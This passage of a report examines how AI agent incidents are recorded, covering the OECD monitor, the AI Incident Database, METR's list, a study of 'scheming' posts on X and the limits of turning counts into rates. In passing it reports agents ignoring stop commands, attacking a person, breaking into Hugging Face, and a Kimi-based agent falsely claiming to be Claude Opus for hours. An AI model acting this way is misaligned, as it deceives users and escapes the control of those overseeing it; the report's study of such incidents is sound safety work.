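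The OECD doesn't verify the stories independently. It collects articles for four days after an event and warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. This is a problem for agent incidents because important details can take longer to emerge. For example, the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh came forward after about a week. The OECD's description of its method also gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards per day, around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

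The OECD monitor's entry on ROME shows how badly the automated process can fail, because it labels ROME an incident on the basis of harms that ROME didn't cause. The summary describes mining and tunnels, but the explanation of why the case counts as an incident never mentions mining. It cites a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, deleted emails, outages at Amazon's cloud service and AI toys instead. The software may have processed a news round-up in which ROME was only one item.

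The OECD's entry on knaithe contradicts itself. The summary attributes the data theft to the AI-driven attacks, while the explanation below it correctly attributes the theft to manual attacks. Neither entry has a field for the model, although both have fields for the industry and the type of harm.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of the number of events. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records a study of nearly 700 cases as one incident, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) does the same with more than 300 cases from July.

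### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database avoids some of these errors by having human editors write its entries. Atherton and McGregor tell the editors to attach later articles to the existing entry and to classify studies of a general pattern as "issues" rather than incidents. But human editing is slower and covers less. For example, the editors created the entry on Yue's inbox almost four months after the event and attached only one news story.

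Under the guide, editors enter the model "when known" and leave out routine "Unknown" tags, so a missing model could mean that nobody knows it or that nobody looked. None of the four main fields records whether the model's weights are public. Someone searching the database for open-weight incidents would have to look up known model names and would miss every case where the source mentioned only OpenClaw.

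Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, accept that some uncertainty about a system's technical details is unavoidable. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the database's reports and compares eight models with expert reviewers. But even a perfect classifier couldn't supply a model name that no source had reported.

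METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents. Of these, 24 come from public documents, all of them from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the list provides little information about agents that people run on downloaded models.

### Counting posts on X

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X to find incidents that never reach the news. They looked for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, and for related behaviour such as disobeying an instruction. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project.

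The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Of those, 112 were about Yue's inbox. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

Claude's scores were reasonably consistent with human judgement. On 52 test posts, its agreement with the two reviewers' shared score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, while the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. But Claude and the reviewers saw only what a user had posted, often a screenshot that could be incomplete or fake. About three quarters of the incidents got the lowest qualifying score.

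Many of the 698 cases would count as malfunctions by this report's definitions. The study lists Yue's agent as having ignored commands to stop, although the commands may not have reached the model in time. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing scheming from ordinary error may be their most fundamental difficulty.

The study doesn't report what share of the incidents involved open-weight models. Claude listed the models mentioned in each post, but the researchers didn't publish the totals. In one example, a user asked an agent running on Kimi, an open-weight model, to start Claude Opus. The agent failed, then claimed to be Opus for seven hours before it admitted it wasn't. This could be deception or confusion, since models sometimes misidentify themselves.

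The method probably undercounts incidents involving open-weight models. China blocks X, and the search terms were in English, so the study would have missed most accidents among the many Chinese users of OpenClaw. Companies may also forbid employees to post transcripts, whichever model they use.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers say more capable models, wider use of agents or changes in what people post could explain this. OpenClaw also appeared and became popular during those months.

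The centre now runs a regular count, the Loss of Control Observatory. The count still relies on users' posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 158 cases for June and 306 for July. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the publicity may have led more people to post about their own agents.

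### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose that in one month people report 10 incidents with open-weight agents and 90 with closed ones. To turn these invented counts into rates, we need the number of agents running, N, and the share of incidents that people report, p. If n is the number of reported incidents, then

rate = n / (p × N)

The same two counts can then give opposite results:

| Invented assumptions | Open-weight incidents per 10,000 agents | Closed incidents per 10,000 agents |
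|---|---|---|
| 100,000 open-weight and 3 million closed agents; people report every incident | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 million open-weight and 3 million closed agents; people report every incident | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 million open-weight and 3 million closed agents; people report 1 in 50 open-weight incidents and 1 in 10 closed ones | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Open-weight agents look worse in the first and third rows and better in the second. Changes over time are ambiguous in the same way. If the number of agents had doubled between June and July, the observatory's count could have nearly doubled without any agent becoming less reliable.

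There appears to be no usable published estimate of how many open-weight agents are running. Downloads don't show what people do with a model, and OpenRouter's rankings leave out local use. Scans for exposed model servers count machines that could run an agent, whether or not they do. Moltbook's figures cover one website in early 2026, and few agents there named their model. Even a good count would be imperfect, because an agent that works all day has more chances to cause harm than one that runs for ten minutes a week.

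### What a useful report would include

A few fields would settle most of the questions that the current record leaves open:

- The exact model and version, any alterations to it, and the evidence for this, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.
- Where the model ran: on its developer's service, another host's servers or the user's own machine.
- The framework, its tools, and whether a person had to approve actions.
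- What the person asked for, and which instructions were in the model's context when it acted.
- Which steps the agent took and which a person took by hand.
- The confirmed harm, listed separately from failed attempts.
- How the incident came to light, and who still has the logs.

Owners of personal agents could often fill in most of these gaps from files on their own computers. Yue's Mac mini, for example, may still hold the log that would show whether the model had read her orders to stop.
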